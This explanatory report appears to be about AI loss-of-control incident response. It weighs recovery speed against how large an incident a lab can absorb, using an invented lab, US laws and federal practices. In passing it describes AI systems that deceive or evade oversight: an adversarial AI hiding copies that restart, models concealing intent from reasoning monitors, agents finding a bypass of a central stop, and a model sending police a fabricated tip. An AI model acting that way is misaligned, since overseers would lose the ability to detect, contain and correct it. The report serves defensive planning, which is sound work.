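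Response capacity also grew in 2026. OpenAI built Control Room and devoted more computing power to monitoring. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. At the software company, the number of people reviewing code rose by half, and AI reviewers covered most of the rest. Training can also help. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of 37 studies in which workplace resilience programmes had a small benefit of 0.21 standard deviations, which shrank to 0.07 by later follow-ups.

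These examples show that control is growing, but not whether it is growing as fast as the load. Only the software company has figures for both, and there the number of reviewers grew half as fast as the work. The answer changes if AI review counts in full as capacity. It probably should for ordinary mistakes, since the rate of reversals stayed flat, but it shouldn't for a shock in which the same weakness affects both the AI that writes the code and the AI that checks it, because that capacity would disappear when people needed it.

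### Tarn a year later

Suppose Tarn, the invented laboratory, spends a year expanding. It starts with 1,000 agents and a response capacity of 20 agents an hour. Checking routine alerts, most of them false alarms, uses five of those 20. Over the year, the number of agents and the number of alerts both quadruple. Tarn also buys tools that stop a misbehaving agent sooner, and its staff always deal with real incidents first. Checking an alert and clearing up afterwards take nearly as long as before.

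| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Response capacity, agents per hour | 20 | 22 | 24 | 25 |
| Capacity used by routine alerts | 5 | 9 | 15 | 20 |
| Spare capacity | 15 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Edge, in agents | 60 | 52 | 36 | 20 |
| Median recovery time | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |

The calculation of the edge uses the same rate of spread for unauthorized activity in October as in January, so the edge falls in proportion to spare capacity. If the larger fleet made activity spread 50% faster, the October edge would be about 13 agents.

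Tarn's managers would see the median recovery time improve every quarter and response capacity rise by 25% over the year. In January, they had staged a burst of 40 agents, and the laboratory had recovered. By July, it could not have recovered from the same burst, but no everyday incident was large enough to reveal this.

The result depends on whether staff could set routine alerts aside in an emergency. If they could, all their capacity would be available for the burst, and the edge would have risen from 80 agents to 100 over the year. But they can't safely ignore alerts unless they know which are false, and during a large incident some alerts that look routine may be part of it. Tarn could find out how much capacity its staff can free by repeating the January exercise on an ordinary working day, with the usual alerts coming in.

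## Reporting both measures and deciding what to strengthen

A requirement to report both measures would have revealed Tarn's shrinking margin by July. Current laws and guidance contain no such requirement, although several of the practices they recommend would help a laboratory absorb larger shocks.

### What laws and official guidance ask for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of the largest AI models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

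These deadlines concern the speed of notification, not recovery. A developer could report an incident within a day and take a month to regain control. A developer that never notices an incident also misses neither deadline, because California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so.

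Late discovery is a problem. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, which went undetected for 72 days. It also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent breached the health services portal, which would be about a month after the company discovered the breach.

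Neither event would clearly qualify as a critical safety incident in California. The law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. A laboratory that barely regained control of 90 agents would not have to report it if there was no deception and nobody was hurt. Even for a qualifying incident, the state's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The form does not have to cover the size of the disturbance or the time to recover.

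Both states also require large developers to submit summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer could include a stress test in such an assessment, but the laws don't require one.

Federal guidance covers more of what happens inside a laboratory. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, summarizes the practices, and the table sorts them by whether they mainly affect the speed of recovery or the width of the basin. The agencies don't sort them this way, and several practices affect both.

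| Practice | Examples | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Narrow permissions, a short list of allowed network connections, limits on copying models | Width |
| 2. Staff readiness | Drills, severity scores, outside auditors | Depends on the size of the drills |
| 3. Monitoring | Several layers of monitors, and "canaries" that reveal agents outside their bounds | Speed |
| 4. Securing the monitors | Staged attacks on the monitors, logs that agents cannot reach | Width |
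| 5. Evidence | Time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs | Neither, but it makes measurement possible |
| 6. Stopping activity | Automatic shutdown, pausing similar agents, revoking credentials | Speed, with some width |
| 7. Checks before restart | Rebuilding from verified copies, replaying the incident against the new controls | Width, at the cost of speed |
| 8–10. Telling affected parties, government and the public | Shared timelines, near-miss reports | Neither |

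Of the ten practices in National Law Review's summary, two mainly concern speed, three concern width, four concern neither, and one could be classified either way. The guidance therefore doesn't mostly reward fast recovery. But time is the only aspect of a developer's response that the two state laws quantify, and none of the ten practices involves finding the largest incident a laboratory could handle, so a laboratory could follow all of them without learning that limit.

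The guidance also has no term for an incident that staff only just contained. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls, and a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. If 40 agents take such actions and staff stop them with no capacity to spare, the event is a control incident, just like one that a single responder ended in a minute.

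Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard record for near-misses that would include the agent's assignment and tools, the boundary it crossed, how people contained it and the conditions for restarting. These records would help more with estimating width if they also included the number of agents involved and how many more the staff could have handled.

The word "uninstructed" leaves another gap. If an outsider plants instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the action counts as instructed under the guidance, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. That makes sense for studying how models behave on their own, but staff still have to stop the agents, so a measure of width should include these attacks.

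Readers can also mistake advice about width for advice about speed. CISA (2026) and partner agencies in five countries published earlier guidance on AI agents in May. TinyFish quotes the guidance's advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", then summarizes it as building systems "to recover fast". But reversibility and containment have at least as much to do with how much can go wrong before recovery fails as with how fast a system recovers.

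### Circuit breakers, escalation and resilience

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental loss, AI systems interact too fast for people to oversee, or people depend on them too much. In an adversarial loss, an AI system intentionally works against human control.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall rapidly, and nuclear plants use similar devices to shut down reactors. They work because separating the systems that feed the dangerous activity ends it. In the oversight model, a circuit breaker shortens the delay before a stop and may slow the spread, so it improves both measures.

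For adversaries, Gruetzemacher recommends that people first isolate the system, then restrict networks and computing power, and in the worst case shut down electricity and other infrastructure. They keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an adversary might have hidden copies of itself that restart when restrictions end. Recovery is deliberately slow, so a target for return time would push people to lift the restrictions too early.

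This plan depends on responders recognizing which kind of incident is under way. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and acknowledges this as a serious limitation. If responders mistake an adversary for an accident, they may reset the system while copies of it remain.

The framework's third element is resilience, which here means preparing society so that fewer losses of control are irreversible. One proposal is to build a hardware check into robots that stops them from working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renews their authorization. Suppose an AI has taken over a large fleet of robots. People may never regain control if they have no way to disable the robots, but with this check they can stop the robots by refusing to renew the authorization. The takeover lies inside the basin of control only in the second case, because the basin depends on the means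 people have to regain control.

Moving a case from "impossible" to "extremely costly" is only a partial gain, because the International AI Safety Report's definition still counts a case as loss of control when recovery is "extremely costly". Gruetzemacher's other kind of resilience can reduce the harm that recovery causes. Food reserves, medical supplies and backup power would make an emergency shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more likely to order one in time.

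Gruetzemacher calls resilience measures "politically tractable and immediately actionable", unlike slowing AI development or solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. The paper makes a good case for circuit breakers inside one company. They resemble safety devices that other industries already use, and OpenAI announced Control Room within four months of discovering its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

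The case is weaker for larger measures, and the paper gives most of the reasons. It is unclear which organisation could list all the conditions that keep recovery possible. Many measures would have limited effect unless countries adopted them widely. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no state has acted on their findings. Meanwhile, a pause, supposedly the harder option, has already happened on a small scale. The Next Web reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks. That is far easier than an international pause, but it shows that "tractable" needs to mean more than a lack of opponents. Few people oppose food reserves, yet governments can neglect them for years if nobody is responsible for building them.

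In the examples, Gruetzemacher also makes the technical assumption that systems which are secure today would withstand a superintelligent AI, and nobody can test that yet.

### What each investment improves

The oversight model can show how investments affect the two measures. Suppose unauthorized activity spreads at a rate of 1 per hour and five responders can each stop 20 agents an hour. The monitor takes an hour to detect a burst, and the responders begin stopping agents 30 minutes later. The second column below gives the time from the start of a three-agent burst until one agent is left.

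| Change | Time to clear a burst of three | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 minutes | 22 agents |
| Stops begin 35 seconds after detection | 68 minutes | 36 agents |
| Detection takes 15 minutes | 51 minutes | 47 agents |
| Ten responders instead of five | 98 minutes | 45 agents |
| Isolation halves the rate of spread | 96 minutes | 94 agents |

Isolation raises the edge more than fourfold, because the burst grows less before staff respond and they can then hold back more agents. A manager who looked only at recovery time would see little reason to pay for isolation and would choose earlier detection or faster stops. Earlier detection does well on both measures. The sizes of the improvements are invented and the costs would differ, so a laboratory would have to enter its own figures before choosing.

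Isolation has to cover accounts as well as computers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop doubted whether isolating one machine would contain an agent that can use many connected services. They wanted more attention to revoking credentials and to containment based on what each agent is authorized to do.

If activity spreads very quickly, the laboratory would do better to buy an automatic stop and divide up its systems than to hire more staff. Participants in the same workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If activity spread at a rate of 10 per hour and staff took half an hour to begin responding, one agent would become 148 in that time. The laboratory would then need 75 responders just to stop the number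 from growing.

Practising work without AI changes neither column while the AI tools are available, but it helps when they fail. Suppose that without the tools, unpractised staff could stop 20 agents an hour and practised staff could stop 60. With the original delays, the edge would be at 4 agents for the unpractised staff and 13 for the practised staff. Practice also makes shutting down all AI systems less disruptive, so managers may be more willing to do it.

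### Costs and conflicts

OpenAI is unusual in having disclosed how much computing power its monitoring uses. The figure is 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power those models use to produce output. If a laboratory monitored half its inference at that rate, monitoring would add 10 percent to its total inference compute. The Next Web notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its inference it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that window.

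The other investments have drawbacks that are harder to see in a budget. Agents in isolated groups may repeat work because they can't share results. Spare responders have little to do in most weeks, so they are an obvious target for cuts. Days without AI reduce output. Small laboratories may struggle with these investments, and Eurasia Review suggests common templates and shared evaluation facilities to spread the cost.

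Automatic systems also stop jobs by mistake. If a laboratory runs 10,000 jobs a day and its monitor wrongly stops one in 1,000, it will have ten wrongful stops a day. If a real incident occurs once a week, staff will see 70 false alarms for every real one, and they may start restarting jobs without checking them. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for large-scale shutdowns, where one false alarm could be catastrophic.

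A central stop creates a different problem because every job depends on it. If a service such as Control Room breaks down, its jobs must either all stop or continue without permission. Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised circuit breaker leave systems disconnected. That preserves control, but an outage could then halt the whole laboratory, including AI tools that responders need. After several outages, managers might add a way to bypass the service, which an agent could find. A laboratory can reduce these risks by running its response tools separately and keeping a second means of stopping agents, such as a physical network switch.

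The same trade-off applies to monitors. The federal practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.) If Tarn stopped every agent whenever its monitor failed, and the stop worked, a long outage would no longer threaten control. But a faulty software update could then stop thousands of agents that had done nothing wrong.

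A quick repair can also make later incidents harder to detect. If developers respond to an alert by training the model until the alerts stop, the model might learn to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. OpenAI has acknowledged that monitoring a model's written reasoning can lead the model to conceal its intent. The federal guidance therefore advises developers to design recovery so that it doesn't reinforce the unwanted behaviour or make it harder to notice.

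### Meeting a recovery target while the margin shrinks

Suppose Tarn's managers had set a target in January of ten minutes for the mean time from detection to stop. Staff had recently stopped 40 simple incidents in ten minutes each and ten difficult ones in 40 minutes each, for a mean of 16 minutes. Suppose Tarn then bought a tool that stopped simple incidents in one minute, and paid for it by cutting the on-call team from 12 people to eight.

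The mean falls to 8.8 minutes, so Tarn meets its target. Nobody has cheated, and every figure in the recovery report is correct. But people still have to clear up after every agent, and a third of those people have left, so response capacity drops from 20 agents an hour to about 13. Routine alerts still take up five of those an hour, so the edge falls from 60 agents to 33.

Managers could also meet the target without making any real change. If they recorded another 50 harmless incidents that the system ended in a minute each, the mean would fall from 16 minutes to 8.5. They could also count every relapse as a new incident or, if the target covered the time until work resumes, restart before checking that the fix worked. Eurasia Review points out that a clean restart doesn't show that anyone has resolved the failure.

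Managers could also game a target for width by warning staff before a drill, testing only the easiest kind of shock or counting a full shutdown as an ordinary recovery. Independent auditors, whom the federal guidance recommends, could prevent much of this by choosing the timing, size and type of drill. Tarn should also not count a lower mean as better control if the largest burst its staff can handle has shrunk.

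### A one-page report for Tarn

A useful report could fit on a page. The figures below are invented and describe Tarn in October, after the year of growth, with its team still at 12. Times are medians, except in the last row. The staged burst happened on an ordinary working day, alongside the usual alerts.

| Return time | One agent | Two to four agents | 15 agents, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 19 | 3 | 1 |
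| Onset to detection | 25 minutes | 20 minutes | Not tested, since staff got an immediate alert |
| Detection to stop | 4 minutes | 27 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| Stop to removal | 15 minutes | 50 minutes | 9 hours |
| Longest, onset to removal | 3 days | 2.1 hours | 14 hours |

The second half of the page covers width, trends and uncertainty.

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Largest staged burst recovered from | 40 agents | 15 agents |
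| Smallest staged burst not recovered from | 80 agents | 25 agents |
| Calculated edge | 60 agents | 20 agents |
| Longest monitor outage survived, with 10 agents | 8 hours | Not retested |
| Spare capacity, agents per hour | 15 | 5 |
| Agents per responder | 83 | 333 |
| Time to stop one staged agent without AI tools | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Staged incidents that the monitor caught | Not tested | 17 of 20 |
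| Untested directions | Night-time bursts; an agent that searches for weaknesses | The same, plus monitor failure and staff absence with the larger fleet |

Tarn should state the uncertainty beside these figures. With 17 catches out of 20, the monitor's true detection rate could plausibly be from 62 to 97 percent. Staff faced bursts of 15 and 25 only once each, so luck may have affected the results. The harmless programs in the exercise also spread at the rate Tarn measured in January. If real activity now spreads 50 percent faster, staff would not recover from a real burst of 15.

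The first row of stop times looks excellent, and on its own would give managers no reason to spend anything. The whole page lets them compare remedies. Cutting the time to stop a single agent from four minutes to two would leave the edge at 20, because clearing up and checking alerts would still take most of the staff's time. Adding three responders would move the edge to about 45, and halving the number of routine alerts would bring it back to 60. After halving the alerts, Tarn would have to repeat the 20 staged incidents to check that the monitor hadn't started to miss real incidents.
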